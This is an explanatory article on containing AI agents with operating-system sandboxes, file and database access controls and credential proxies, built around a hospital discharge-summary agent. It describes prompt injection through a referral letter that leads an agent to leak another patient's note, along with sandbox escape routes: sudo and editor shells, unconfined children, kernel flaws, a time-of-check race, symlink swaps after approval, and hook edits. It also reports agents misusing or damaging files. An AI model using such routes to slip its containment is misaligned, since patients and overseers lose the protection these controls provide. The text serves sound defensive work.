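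In June 2026, Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* presented a newer system, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). Developers state which files and network destinations a program may use, and MXC enforces these limits with one of several kinds of sandbox. One kind, process isolation, restricts a program inside the user's own environment. Another, session isolation, gives the agent a separate Windows session under its own account, and Windows attributes everything the agent does there to that account.

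MXC became generally available on Windows 11 in October, according to Millward's *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (2026), but an agent that uses it doesn't necessarily have its own account. In an August copy of the project's code repository, Microsoft classed session isolation as experimental and warned developers not to treat any MXC configuration as a security boundary yet. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a coding agent that runs in the user's session and whose processes are tagged to show which activity came from the agent. Codex has supported MXC since September, but Navigara's *iceweasel-oai* (2026), which collects an OpenAI engineer's code changes, shows that OpenAI left it off by default.

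Windows 365 for Agents goes furthest, moving the agent to a separate computer in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's *Security overview* says the agent has its own account in Entra, the company's identity service. Microsoft's *Identity security* adds that agents never reuse or impersonate a user's credentials.

| Arrangement | Account that runs the agent's commands | Access to the user's files |
|---|---|---|
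| Codex, two-account sandbox | `CodexSandboxOffline` or `CodexSandboxOnline` | Reads widely by default, writes in the working folder |
| Codex, fallback sandbox | The user's | Reads what the user can, writes in the working folder |
| Windows agent preview | A separate account for each agent | Reads and writes six folders if allowed |
| MXC process isolation | The user's | What the policy allows |
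| MXC session isolation | A separate account | What the policy allows |
| Windows 365 for Agents | A separate account on a cloud computer | None on the user's own computer unless someone connects them |

### Keeping both identities

When an agent acts for a person, the hospital needs to be able to identify both. If the agent opens a chart under the physician's account, the system attributes the access to the physician, who may never have seen that chart. If the agent uses its own account, the system identifies the agent but not the person who asked.

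Sharma and Shah (2026) argue in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* that an ordinary process cannot express on whose behalf an agent is working, because it mainly represents a running program and its use of resources. They propose giving each agent its own identity, with permissions that have a stated scope and time limit. The paper reports no tests of this design, but the limitation it describes does exist in Linux's permission checks.

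Linux's audit system can partly link an agent's actions to the person who started it. When a person logs in, the system attaches a login ID to the session, and processes started in that session inherit the ID even if they switch to another account. This works for an agent that a physician starts from a terminal. An agent that runs as a background service usually has no login ID, and if ten physicians send it requests, the kernel cannot tell them apart. The runtime then has to verify each physician's identity and record it with the agent's account and the task.

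The system also needs to consider both the agent's identity and the user's when it decides what to allow. Suppose an agent's account covers a physician's 15 patients, and a nurse who cares for four of them asks the agent for a chart. If the system checks only the agent's account, the nurse can obtain any of the 15 charts, and the agent becomes a confused deputy. The agent should open only the four charts that both it and the nurse may see. Codex's first design likewise allowed a write only if both the user and the `sandbox-write` identifier had permission. Linux checks permission bits against a single user ID, so a hospital would have to start the nurse's task under an account limited to those four patients.

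Microsoft has not finished the part of its system that helps distinguish an agent's activity from a user's. In its October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, it promised that Windows would "soon" let Entra help do this.

### Shared accounts, sudo and growing roles

Many workplaces have a login that several people share, such as one for a ward computer. An agent running under it can open everything those people can, and neither the account nor Linux's login ID identifies who made a request. Running several agents under one account also removes the protection between them. On a typical Linux system, a process can stop another process under the same account and read its environment variables, where developers often put passwords and keys. Two physicians' agents on one account could therefore read each other's drafts and take each other's credentials.

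Some programs let an account exceed its normal rights. The best known, `sudo`, runs a command as another user, usually root, if the administrator's rules permit it. An agent account that can run any command through `sudo` without a password can access the whole computer, whatever the permissions on the patient folders. Even a narrow rule can grant more than it appears to. If it lets the agent edit one settings file as root with a text editor that can start a shell, the agent can get a root shell. On a standard installation of Docker, a common tool for running programs in containers, any account in the group that controls Docker has root's powers. The agent's account should have none of these rights. A trusted launcher can also use `sudo` to start the agent under an account with fewer rights than the launcher's own.

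Roles also tend to gain access over time. If a summary omits an allergy because the note is in an old file, the quickest fix is to give the whole `summary` group access to the archive. With 120 discharges a day, one year's archive holds about 43,800 hospital stays, so this change would increase the agent's access from 600 records to about 44,400. Such a change can easily go unnoticed, and Linux group membership doesn't expire.

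Microsoft's principles for Windows agents call for permissions that are specific and time-limited. A hospital can approximate this on Linux by having the program that grants access to a folder also revoke that access after a set period. Running processes keep the groups they started with, so the program also has to restart the agent after removing its account from a group.

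## How does the kernel hold an agent inside its limits?

Separate accounts and Linux file permissions don't stop an agent from copying anything it can read into a folder that other accounts can open, or from making outgoing network connections. The kernel has other mechanisms that can block both, but each checks something different, so a sandbox usually combines several.

### A forbidden file and a forbidden connection

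Suppose the discharge-summary agent runs under the account `agent`, and a staff member has mistakenly made another patient's folder readable to every account. The agent follows instructions hidden in a referral letter. It runs one command to open the other patient's note and another to connect to a stranger's server, and ordinary permissions allow both.

To open the note, the command's process stores the file's path in its own memory and calls `openat` with a pointer, the memory address where the path begins. To reach the server, the process calls `connect` with a pointer to the server's IP address and port, a number that identifies a service on a computer (normally 443 for secure web traffic). The kernel follows the pointer to identify the file or server. Some mechanisms act after this step and can check the actual file or server, while others act before it and have only the pointer.

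### SELinux and AppArmor

SELinux and AppArmor are Linux security modules that provide mandatory access control. Ubuntu's *AppArmor* explains that the kernel intercepts an operation at a fixed point in its code, looks up the rules for the process, and allows or refuses the operation. A security module can further restrict what ordinary permissions allow, but it can't override their refusal.

According to Red Hat's *Getting started with SELinux*, every process and file has an SELinux label, and the kernel refuses any access that no policy rule allows. An administrator could label the agent's processes `agent_t`, the current patient's documents `summary_source_t` and all other charts `chart_t`. If no rule lets `agent_t` read `chart_t`, the agent can't open the other patient's note, despite the mistake in the folder's permissions. It also can't copy a note into the public folder `/tmp` unless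 a rule allows it. Ports have labels too, so the policy can stop the agent from connecting to web ports. But if the model service and the stranger's server both use port 443, a rule based on port labels can't allow one and block the other.

If all 600 inpatients' charts have the same label, an SELinux rule for that label applies to all of them. SELinux can divide files further with categories, but a program then has to assign the right category to each file and each agent process. Red Hat's standard policy mainly covers system services such as web servers, so an administrator has to write rules for the agent before SELinux restricts it much.

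AppArmor controls file access by path. An administrator writes a profile, a text file that lists what a program may do, and loads it into the kernel. The profile could allow the agent to read everything under the current patient's folder, and the kernel would then refuse the other patient's note because no rule covers its path. Ubuntu's manual page for these profiles, *apparmor.d*, also describes network rules that name the remote IP address and port. Such a rule could allow the model service and refuse the stranger's server. The profile enforces the address and port only if the kernel and the policy version it declares both support such rules.

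The difference between labels and paths matters when people move files. If a staff member moves another patient's note into the agent's folder by mistake, AppArmor's rule for that folder applies to the note immediately, so the agent can read it. Under SELinux, the moved note normally keeps its old label, so the agent still can't read it. A copy would usually take the new folder's label, so the agent could read the copy.

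AppArmor profiles also specify what happens when the agent starts another program. The new program can keep the agent's limits, switch to its own profile, or run unconfined. If a profile lets the agent start an unconfined shell, the agent can easily use that shell to bypass every other rule. Both systems have a trial mode that logs violations without blocking them, so administrators can test a policy before enforcing it.

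### Landlock

An administrator has to load the rules for SELinux and AppArmor, which is awkward when every task needs different limits. Landlock lets a process restrict itself without administrator rights. In the procedure described in *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), the process lists the kinds of action to control, adds rules that permit some of them in particular folders, and makes a system call to enforce the rules. The limits then apply to the process and everything it starts. The process can add limits later but cannot remove any.

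A launcher, the program that starts the agent's commands, could use Landlock to restrict itself to reading files in the patient's folder, reading and writing files in the draft folder, and running programs under `/usr`. Any command it then started would inherit these limits, so it couldn't open the other patient's note or copy a note into `/tmp`. Landlock also requires an ordinary process to give up the ability to gain rights from the programs it starts, so the agent can't use `sudo` to become root.

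For network connections, Landlock checks only the port, so a rule that allows port 443 for the model service also allows connections to the stranger's server on that port. Landlock has covered TCP, which carries most web traffic, since version 4 of its interface, and UDP, which carries most website name lookups, since version 10.

Landlock has gaps that the launcher must allow for. It can't yet restrict `chmod`, so the agent could still change the permissions on its own draft. Files that the process opened before it restricted itself are exempt, so the launcher has to close any that the agent shouldn't have. Landlock also controls only the kinds of action that the launcher lists, so if the launcher lists reading but omits writing, only ordinary permissions limit where the agent can write.

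Older kernels support fewer restrictions. Salaün advises developers to apply whatever the running kernel supports, so that their programs still work on older computers. That makes sense for most software, because some protection is better than none. But a launcher that handles patient records should refuse to start if a restriction it needs is missing, because hospital staff may otherwise rely on a limit that the kernel does not enforce.

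### Namespaces

Namespaces control what a process can find. A mount namespace gives the process its own view of the folders, and a network namespace gives it its own network links. The launcher could build a view that contains only system programs, the current patient's folder and the draft folder. Trying to open the other patient's note with `openat` then fails because no such file exists in that view. A new network namespace has no link to the outside, so the connection fails as well. Containers, which run a program apart from others with its own set of files, rely on namespaces, and so does bubblewrap, a small tool for starting sandboxed commands.

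Salaün notes that namespaces are not designed for access control and lack fine-grained restrictions. The launcher can make a folder read-only, but it can't use a namespace to allow one server and refuse another. To do that, it has to connect the network namespace to something that filters the traffic.

Whether a program needs administrator rights to create namespaces depends on the computer. Linux normally lets any process create a user namespace, where the process holds all of root's powers. It can use them to create mount and network namespaces, but not to control the rest of the computer. These powers also let an ordinary program reach parts of the kernel that usually only root can use, which gives an attacker more code to search for flaws. AppArmor can therefore deny user namespaces to programs whose profiles don't allow them. On a workstation that does this, an administrator has to approve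 any sandbox that needs namespaces. Since version 12, Landlock can also stop the agent's commands from creating their own namespaces.

### Seccomp filters and control groups

A seccomp filter is a small program that the kernel runs at the start of each system call. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, the filter receives the call's number and arguments but cannot follow pointers. When a process calls `openat`, the filter gets a memory address instead of a path, so it can't distinguish the other patient's note from a permitted one. It also can't check the destination of a `connect` call, because that address is passed by pointer too.

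A filter can still refuse all internet connections, because the earlier system call `socket`, which prepares a connection, takes the type of network as a plain number. It can also block `chmod`, which Landlock can't. Its main use is to reduce how much kernel code a program can reach, since most programs never need many of the available system calls. The Linux kernel documentation warns that filtering "isn't a sandbox" and recommends combining it with other controls. A process can install a filter without administrator rights under the same condition as Landlock, and its child processes inherit the filter.

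Control groups limit the memory, processor time and number of processes that a group of programs can use, so that a runaway command doesn't slow down or crash a computer that other people need. They don't stop either forbidden attempt, because opening one note or making one connection takes very few resources. An administrator normally sets them up, but can delegate part of that control to an ordinary account.

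When a process calls `openat`, the kernel first runs the seccomp filter, then looks up the path in the process's mount namespace. As it finds and opens the file, it checks ordinary permissions and runs the security modules' checks. The call succeeds only if every check allows it.

| Mechanism | Opening the other patient's note | Connecting to the stranger's server | What its rules cannot express | Administrator rights |
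|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELinux | Fails if no rule covers the note's label | Fails if no rule covers the port's label | Different access to files with identical labels | Needed |
| AppArmor | Fails if no rule covers the path | Fails if the rules exclude the protocol or, where supported, the address and port | Access by the contents of a file or message | Needed |
| Landlock | Fails if no rule covers the folder | Fails if no rule covers the port | Access to one server but not another on the same port | Not needed |
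| Namespaces | Fails because the note is not in view | Fails because there is no outside link | Access to one server but not another | Not needed if the system lets ordinary accounts create them |
| Seccomp filter | Cannot single out the note | Fails only if the filter blocks all internet connections | Access to a particular path or server | Not needed |
| Control group | No effect | No effect | Access to particular data | Needed unless an administrator delegates control |

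### Why a shared kernel is a shared risk

These mechanisms all depend on one kernel, which enforces the limits on every program on the computer, including the agent. The agent's commands constantly make system calls to the kernel. Suppose a hospital server runs agents for 40 clinicians, each with its own account and access to the records of 15 different patients. If one agent's command exploits a flaw to take control of the kernel, the separate accounts no longer protect the records, and that agent can reach all 600 instead of 15. Attackers have escaped from containers through flaws in the shared kernel and in the software that manages containers.

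NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists bubblewrap, Docker containers and the built-in macOS and Windows sandboxes among the sandboxes that share the host computer's kernel. The guidance describes the shared kernel as a particular problem for agents because they routinely write and run new code. An attacker who controls the agent's instructions can have it run code aimed at a kernel flaw.

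gVisor puts a second kernel between the agent's commands and the host. This kernel runs in user space, meaning as an ordinary program without the host kernel's special access to the hardware. When a command calls `openat`, gVisor handles the call and looks for the note among the files that the sandbox was given. It handles `connect` in the same way. gVisor still needs the host kernel for its own work, but it uses a smaller set of system calls than Linux offers to ordinary programs. An attacker would normally have to defeat gVisor first and then find a flaw in the part of the host kernel that gVisor uses. Some programs run more slowly under gVisor, an overhead that one healthcare company has measured, and some fail because it doesn't reproduce every detail of Linux.

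A microVM, run by a program such as Firecracker, is a small virtual machine with its own complete kernel. A command's system calls go to that kernel, which can't read the other patient's note unless someone has put it on the virtual disk. The connection leaves through a virtual network card, and the host can block it. Even if a command takes over the microVM's kernel, it is still inside the virtual machine. To protect the host, the hospital has to trust the processor's virtualisation features, the host kernel's code for using them, and Firecracker itself. An administrator normally has to grant access to the virtualisation features before a user can start a microVM.

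NVIDIA recommends full virtualisation and describes gVisor as better than a shared kernel but potentially weaker than a virtual machine. Neither gVisor nor a virtual machine protects data that is already inside the sandbox with the agent, such as the mailbox in the agent Ash's virtual machine. Two agents in one microVM share its kernel, so a hospital that relies on microVMs to keep patients' data apart needs a separate microVM for each task.

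### Sandlock

On a developer's workstation, an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, and its user often lacks administrator rights. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a sandbox for this setting that needs no administrator rights, container images or control groups. Its main idea is to separate rules that are fixed before a command starts from decisions that depend on what the command does.

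Sandlock has the kernel enforce the fixed rules. Landlock enforces the lists of folders and ports, and a seccomp filter blocks system calls that the command should never make. A supervisor, which is a separate process that runs alongside the command, makes the remaining decisions. A seccomp filter can pause a system call and notify such a process, which can look up the path or address that the filter can't read. If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can decide safely, Sandlock refuses the call.

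Different mechanisms therefore handle the two forbidden attempts. Landlock refuses to open the other patient's note without involving the supervisor. If the policy allows connections only to the model service, the filter pauses `connect` while the supervisor compares the server's address with the permitted ones. Sandlock looks up the addresses of permitted websites once, at the start, so an attacker can't later redirect a permitted name to another server. The supervisor can also send web traffic through a local program that checks which page the command is requesting. For encrypted traffic, this works only if the command trusts a certificate that Sandlock issues.

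A supervisor can also tighten the rules while a command is running. Installing software packages needs a network connection, but testing the software afterwards may not. Wang and Zheng let the agent's runtime cut off the network when the test program starts. Sandlock can also hold a command's file changes in a separate layer until the runtime accepts or discards them, but it can't undo a message already sent over the network.

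Tasks can also run in stages, each in its own sandbox. For example, one stage could read a chart without network access and pass selected text to a second stage that has network access but can't open the chart. The kernel could then enforce a separation between Willison's three dangerous capabilities. But Sandlock does not check the text that passes between stages, so an attacker who controls the first stage could pass the whole chart to the second.

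### The race between checking and using

A supervisor that checks system calls can introduce a flaw of its own. The address in a `connect` call is in the command's memory, and a process can have several threads, which are sequences of instructions that run at the same time and share that memory. An attack on a careless supervisor would go like this:

1. One thread calls `connect` with a pointer to the model service's address.
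2. The supervisor reads the address, finds it on the list and tells the kernel to continue.
3. Another thread replaces the address in memory with that of the stranger's server.
4. The kernel follows the pointer and connects to the stranger's server.

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. The Linux manual page for the notification mechanism, *seccomp_unotify(2)*, says developers must not use it to make security decisions. A supervisor should let a call continue only if the kernel or another mechanism would block the call if its arguments changed. Salaün also warns that race conditions can arise when ordinary processes enforce restrictions on kernel resources.

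Sandlock handles the race in one of three ways, depending on the system call. For file paths, it relies on Landlock's fixed rules, which the kernel applies to the file it actually opens. The supervisor does not make security decisions from the path in memory.

For connections, the supervisor copies the address from the command's memory once. It confirms that the paused call is still waiting, checks the copy, and makes the connection itself using a duplicate of the command's socket (the endpoint for the connection). The original call never continues, so changing the address in the command's memory afterward has no effect. This fits the manual page, which gives the notification mechanism's purpose as acting on a program's behalf.

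The hardest case is `execve`, which replaces the program running in a process with another. The supervisor can't make this call for the command, so the kernel has to continue the command's own call. If the runtime needs to inspect the new program's arguments, Sandlock first freezes every thread and process that could change them. It also tracks newly created processes so that it can freeze them too. If it can't do this, it refuses to start the program.

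This last method is more fragile than keeping a copy because it depends on Sandlock finding everything that shares the memory. Wang and Zheng limit the damage from a mistake by not treating the arguments as a security boundary. An attacker could easily evade a rule against the download program `curl` anyway, by renaming it or writing another program that does the same job. The limits on files and network access apply whatever the program is called.

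### What Wang and Zheng tested

Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock on one workstation with a six-core AMD processor, 8 GB of memory and Linux 6.18. Their ten checks included reading and writing outside the permitted folders, connecting to an unlisted server, and exceeding limits on memory and the number of processes. Sandlock allowed or blocked each action as its policy required. None of the checks tried to exploit the race, so they are better evidence that the ordinary rules work than that Sandlock can withstand a determined attacker.

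The extra work had little effect on speed. Redis, a widely used database program, handled about 75,200 write requests a second under Sandlock and 75,500 without it. Sending small messages through the supervisor raised the typical round-trip time from 20 to 55 microseconds. This delay is negligible for an agent, because a call to a model usually takes at least a tenth of a second.

Sandlock's limits on memory and processor time are weaker than those set by control groups. The supervisor counts the memory that a command requests through certain system calls, so it misses some memory obtained in other ways. Wang and Zheng consider these limits sufficient against accidental overuse but recommend control groups against deliberate attacks.

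Wang and Zheng's design does not address several threats: flaws in the host kernel, attackers who already have administrator rights, deliberate exhaustion of resources shared across the kernel, and side channels, which reveal information through effects such as timing. It also requires the kernel, the supervisor and the agent's runtime to work correctly. For computers that serve several users who may attack one another, they recommend a microVM instead.

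### What does it cost to start a sandbox?

Wang and Zheng give these approximate start-up times. Rootless Docker is a version of Docker that runs without root's powers.

| Sandbox | Kernel that handles the agent's system calls | What must work correctly to protect the host | Start-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | The host's | Host kernel, supervisor and agent runtime | 6 ms |
| bubblewrap | The host's | Host kernel and bubblewrap | 30 ms |
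| Firecracker | The microVM's own | Virtualisation hardware, the host kernel's support for it, and Firecracker | 100 ms |
| gVisor | gVisor's, in user space | gVisor and the host kernel beneath it | 200 ms |
| Rootless Docker | The host's | Host kernel and Docker | 300 ms |

Some figures in the table are more reliable than others. Wang and Zheng timed Sandlock running a command that prints a line of text and took the median of 20 runs. They also timed ordinary Docker, which took about 44 times as long. They do not explain how they obtained the figures for the other sandboxes, so small differences in the table mean little.

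Total start-up time also depends on how often the agent needs a new sandbox. If it runs 200 commands, each in its own sandbox, start-up adds about 1.2 seconds with Sandlock and a minute with rootless Docker. If all 200 share one sandbox, Docker adds only 0.3 seconds. A discharge summary concerns one patient, so its commands can usually share a sandbox. Start-up time is therefore a poor reason for a hospital to choose a shared kernel over a microVM, although a developer who wants different limits for each command may reasonably prefer Sandlock.

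### Tools that run outside the sandbox

A sandbox around an agent's commands, like the Codex sandbox, may not cover the agent's other tools. Suppose the runtime can read a file either by starting `cat` in a sandboxed process or by calling a function built into its own code. Landlock restricts the process that applies the rules and any processes it starts afterwards, but not its parent process. `cat` would therefore fail to open the other patient's note, while the built-in function would succeed because it runs in the unrestricted runtime.

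NVIDIA reports that many agents sandbox only their command-line tools. File editors and search tools often run outside the sandbox, where only the runtime's own checks limit them. So do hooks, which are commands the runtime runs automatically at certain moments, and the local servers that provide extra tools. A tool server started before the sandbox does not inherit the sandbox's limits.

These gaps can also let a sandboxed command escape later. If the command can edit the runtime's settings, it can add a hook that the runtime later runs without restrictions. NVIDIA therefore requires blocking the agent from changing any of these settings, even those in its working folder. Only the user should be able to change them, and only by hand.

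A more complete solution is to restrict the runtime itself. Sandlock can apply its fixed Landlock rules to the runtime's own process, but not its supervisor, which has to run in a separate process. Before version 8, Landlock restricted only the thread that applied the rules and anything that thread started, so on kernels with an earlier version, the runtime has to restrict itself before it creates other threads.

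The runtime needs more access than most of its commands because it has to contact the model service. A hospital can use two sandboxes, one inside the other. The outer one would let the runtime reach the patient's folder, the draft folder and the model service, and the inner one would run commands without network access. Built-in tools then could not open another patient's chart, and a hijacked command could not contact an outside server directly.

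## How can file access be narrowed to the records a task needs?

If each patient's documents are in a separate folder, the operating system can show an agent one folder and hide the others. If many patients' records are in one database, the database or a program in front of it has to separate them. In both cases, somebody first has to decide which records the task needs. US health privacy law requires hospitals to make a similar decision about their staff.

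### The minimum necessary standard

HIPAA's Privacy Rule has a "minimum necessary" standard (45 CFR 164.502(b)). According to *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services, a hospital must take reasonable steps to limit the protected health information it uses, discloses or requests to what the purpose requires. Its policies must identify who needs access, to which categories of information, and under what conditions.

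The treatment exception to HIPAA's minimum necessary standard covers only disclosures to a health care provider and requests by one. HHS's *FAQ 208* explains that uses of information for treatment are not exempt. On this reading, the standard applies when a physician's agent reads a chart inside the hospital to draft a discharge summary, but not when the hospital sends the finished summary to the patient's next clinician.

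The standard still lets hospitals give doctors and nurses access to entire medical records for treatment if their policies explicitly state and justify this, and HHS does not require hospitals to review each use. A hospital might therefore meet the standard while giving an agent access to far more than one patient's folder.

The guidance dates from 2003, and the Privacy Rule is changing. *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes* (Hellman, 2026) reports that HHS published a final rule on 19 November that eases information sharing for care coordination. Hospitals have 240 days from publication to comply, according to *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026). Anyone writing an access policy for agents now should check it against the new rule.

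A computer can enforce much of such a policy. An account identifies who is requesting access, folders or database fields can represent categories of information, and an expiry time is one kind of condition. But the kernel can't determine whether writing a discharge summary required the chart that the agent opened.

### Mounting one patient's folder

The launcher can use a mount namespace to show the agent only the patient's folder, which it mounts (attaches) inside the sandbox. If the mount is read-only, even a file's owner can't edit the file or change its permission bits through that mount. This protects the notes from alteration, but the agent can still read and disclose them.

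The launcher can also copy selected files into the sandbox, which lets it leave out individual documents. But the copies don't update when the originals change, so the agent could miss a blood result that arrives while it is writing. For files the agent creates, Anthropic suggests a temporary folder that exists only in memory. The folder disappears when the container stops, so the launcher has to save the draft first.

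Access through a mount can end with the task. If the launcher makes the mount in the sandbox's own namespace, the kernel removes it after the last process there exits. A forgotten background process can keep the mount in place, so the launcher has to stop every process in the sandbox when the task ends. Ending access doesn't delete chart text the agent has already copied into its notes or sent to the model provider.

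### Holding changes for review

Some tasks require changes to existing files, such as correcting a clinic's phone number in 200 appointment letters. A copy-on-write workspace lets the agent make these changes without altering the originals. When the agent first changes a letter, the system makes a private copy and uses it for the agent's later reads and writes of that letter. A person then reviews the changes and accepts or discards them.

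*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Of the 207 reports with confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, 44% involved writing to files, 39% deletion and 17% leaked secrets. Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases involved some permanent loss. People usually post such reports after something goes wrong, so the figures describe the kinds of failure but not how often agents fail.

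Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux filesystem in which an agent's changes become permanent only when the user accepts them. After each command, the agent receives a list of the files the command created, changed or deleted, and it can restore the files to an earlier state.

YoloFS was tested on 11 programming tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. In one, a tool that was supposed to check code for errors deleted source files. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in 8 tasks. In the other 3, it accepted the damage as normal, but the user could still reject the changes. Without YoloFS, Claude Code failed to prevent the damage in 10 of the 11 tasks. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to notice. An altered dose in one of 200 letters would be much harder for the agent and the reviewer to spot.

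A hospital that only needs to decide at the end of a task whether to keep the agent's changes can use OverlayFS, which is part of Linux. OverlayFS is less suitable for undoing individual commands because renaming a file makes it copy the whole file, and in tests by Zhong and colleagues it could not create more than about 50 snapshots.

Holding back changes can't undo a disclosure, so YoloFS also controls reads. For each path, the user can allow access, deny it, make it read-only, or have YoloFS ask before any access or only before writes. When YoloFS needs to ask, it pauses the command and shows the user the path and the type of access. If nobody answers in time, it denies access.

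### A file's name and the file itself

A rule such as "allow files in this patient's folder" identifies files by path, but the same path can lead to different files at different times. On Linux and macOS, the kernel uses the path to find the file's inode, a numbered record that describes the file and where its contents are, and then reads that file.

- A symbolic link is a small file that contains another path. A link called `referral.txt` can lead to another patient's note.
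- A hard link is a second name for the same inode, so one note can appear in two patients' folders.
- Renaming can put a different file or folder behind a name that a program has already checked.
- On a standard macOS disk, `.ENV` and `.env` are the same file, although a program that compares the text treats them as different.

Permission bits belong to the inode, so they apply whichever name a process uses to open the file. A check in the agent's runtime may compare only the text of the path, so a link with an allowed path can bypass it. With a selective mount, a symbolic link to a chart outside the sandbox won't resolve, but a hard link inside the mounted folder can still open another patient's note if the permission bits allow it.

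*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) traces many attacks on coding agents to this gap. In one disclosed case, six assistants wrote to a project file that was a link to a file in the user's home directory. Their approval messages showed only the link's name.

Commey's solution is to identify the actual file, decide whether to allow access to it, and check that it is still the same file at the moment of use. In the prototype, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), the agent runs in a macOS sandbox and can't read even its own working folder directly. It has to ask a broker, a separate trusted process. The broker handles a request to read a file as follows:

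1. It checks the agent's signature and confirms that the request is new.
2. It follows any links to the actual file and records the inode number.
3. It applies the policy to that file. If the policy requires approval, or the file has more than one hard link, it waits for a person to decide.
4. It writes a record of the permission to its log.
5. It opens the path again one folder at a time, refuses any symbolic link, and compares the inode number with the recorded one.
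6. It returns the contents and logs the result.

Approvals also apply to the file itself, expire after ten minutes and work only once. An earlier version of ZTAC tied them to the text of the request. The agent could ask to read `cert.txt`, a link to a test certificate, and get a reviewer's approval. It could then point the link at a file of passwords and use the same approval to read that. This mistake is easy to make, even for a programmer who is looking for it. Commey found eight flaws in the prototype while building and reviewing it, and seven involved a gap between a name and the file or other object it referred to.

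Commey ran 74 scripted attacks against ZTAC and several simpler defences:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 74 |
| List of permitted tools | 66 |
| List of permitted tools and a sandbox for commands | 56 |
| ZTAC's broker without the sandbox around the agent | 12 |
| Full ZTAC | 2 |

Full ZTAC blocked 58 attacks and held 14 for a reviewer. The two that succeeded sent a secret key to a permitted server, one by encoding it and the other by splitting it in half. When Commey removed the approval step, 18 more attacks succeeded, which means much of the protection depends on a careful reviewer. Commey designed both the attacks and the defence and tested them on one small Python project, so ZTAC might do worse against other people's attacks.

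ZTAC's restrictions prevented some ordinary work. It completed 43 of 46 single operations but only 4 of 7 longer workflows, partly because it doesn't let programs start other programs. The delay was only about 4 milliseconds for a request that did no other work.

ZTAC's check also assumes that no outside program changes the folder while the broker handles a request. That assumption would be unsafe on a ward where staff and record software update the same folder. Giving each task a private copy of the files would avoid the problem.

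### Many patients in one database

Suppose the hospital keeps the notes of all 600 inpatients in one database. If the database is a single file that the agent opens directly, permission to read one patient's notes lets the agent read everyone's. More often, a database server owns the files and the agent sends it queries. The kernel then checks only the server's access to the files, so file permissions can't limit which patients' notes the agent receives. The database can't distinguish between users either if they all connect through a service account, a single login that an application uses for everyone.

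A row-level rule makes the database add a condition to every query. In this example for the PostgreSQL database, each row of the `notes` table holds one note. The `grants` table lists which login may see which patient, and until when.

```sql
ALTER TABLE notes ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY task_notes ON notes FOR SELECT USING (
  EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM grants
          WHERE grants.login = current_user
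            AND grants.patient_id = notes.patient_id
            AND grants.expires > now()));
```

If the agent asks for every note in the table, it receives only those of the patient in its current grant. New queries return nothing after the expiry time, even if nobody removes the grant. The agent's login must not be able to change `grants`. It also must not own the `notes` table or have administrator rights, because PostgreSQL normally exempts owners and administrators from these rules. Each task needs a separate login, since a shared one would combine the grants of every task that uses it.

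Column-level rules limit which fields a login can read. The agent could see a note's date and text but not the fields for the patient's home address and insurance number. These rules can't remove an address that a nurse typed into the note's text.

The hospital can also give the agent a narrow query tool instead of a database login. The tool runs outside the sandbox, accepts a few fixed requests, such as "current medication list" or "results since admission", and runs the queries itself. The launcher should specify the patient for each task. If the model chooses the patient and the tool doesn't check that choice, the tool becomes a confused deputy, and the agent can use it to reach any of the 600 patients' records. Fixed requests are less flexible than a database login, because programmers have to extend the tool whenever clinicians need a new kind of information.

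| Arrangement | Patients within reach | Information within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Database file that the agent can open | 600 | Everything in the file |
| Service account without row rules | 600 | Everything the account can query |
| Row rules for one clinician's patients | 15 | All fields in the permitted tables |
| Row and column rules for one task | 1 | Selected fields |
| Query tool that the launcher limits to one patient | 1 | The results of its fixed requests |

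### Choosing who may receive each item

An agent may be allowed to read a record but not to send it to everyone. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents GAAP, a system that sets permissions for each combination of data item and recipient. For example, a user might allow an insurer to receive a policy number but not a home address.

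GAAP stores private values outside the model and gives the model only their names, such as "date of birth". The model writes a plan that refers to these names, and a separate program carries it out. This program labels each value with its source and applies the same label to anything derived from it. Before sending data to any service, including the model provider, the program checks whether the user has allowed that recipient to have every labelled item, and prompts the user if it finds no earlier decision.

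GAAP also logs what each service has received. If the agent gave an insurer a policy number last week, GAAP treats the insurer's next reply as possibly containing that number, unless a description of the service rules this out. Someone has to write and check these descriptions, because GAAP can miss a disclosure if one is wrong.

Stanley and colleagues tried seven prompt injections on each of 20 tasks, and none made GAAP disclose data without permission. All seven succeeded on some tasks against an unprotected agent, and five still did when a second model checked the agent's tool calls. On two larger sets of tasks, GAAP took an average of 188 seconds per task instead of 28, and model fees were 2.9 times as high. Its task success rate was up to 10% lower than the unprotected agent's.

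This method works for filling in an insurance form, because the agent can copy values into it without the model seeing them. A discharge summary is harder, because the model has to read the notes to summarise them. The user has to let the model provider receive the notes, and GAAP can then control only where else they go. GAAP doesn't protect private data that the user types into the prompt or prevent an agent from altering records.

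### Credentials and the credential proxy

A file containing one database password may be more sensitive than any single chart, because the password could open all 600 patients' records, even after the agent's task had ended. Mounting the file read-only does not protect the password, since a thief only needs to read it. Anthropic warns that keys are often stored in `.env` settings files, saved Git passwords, and the configuration files of cloud services. The launcher should leave such files out of the sandbox.

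The agent may still need a service that requires a key. A credential proxy, which is a separate process outside the sandbox, can make authenticated requests without revealing the key. For a hospital's laboratory results service, it would work like this:

1. An administrator stores the key where the proxy can read it and the agent can't.
2. The launcher gives the sandbox a connection to the proxy and no other network access.
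3. The agent sends the proxy a request for a patient's results, without a key.
4. The proxy checks the request against a list of permitted services and actions.
5. The proxy adds the key and sends the request to the results service over an encrypted connection.
6. The service checks the key and returns the results. The proxy logs the exchange and passes the results to the agent.

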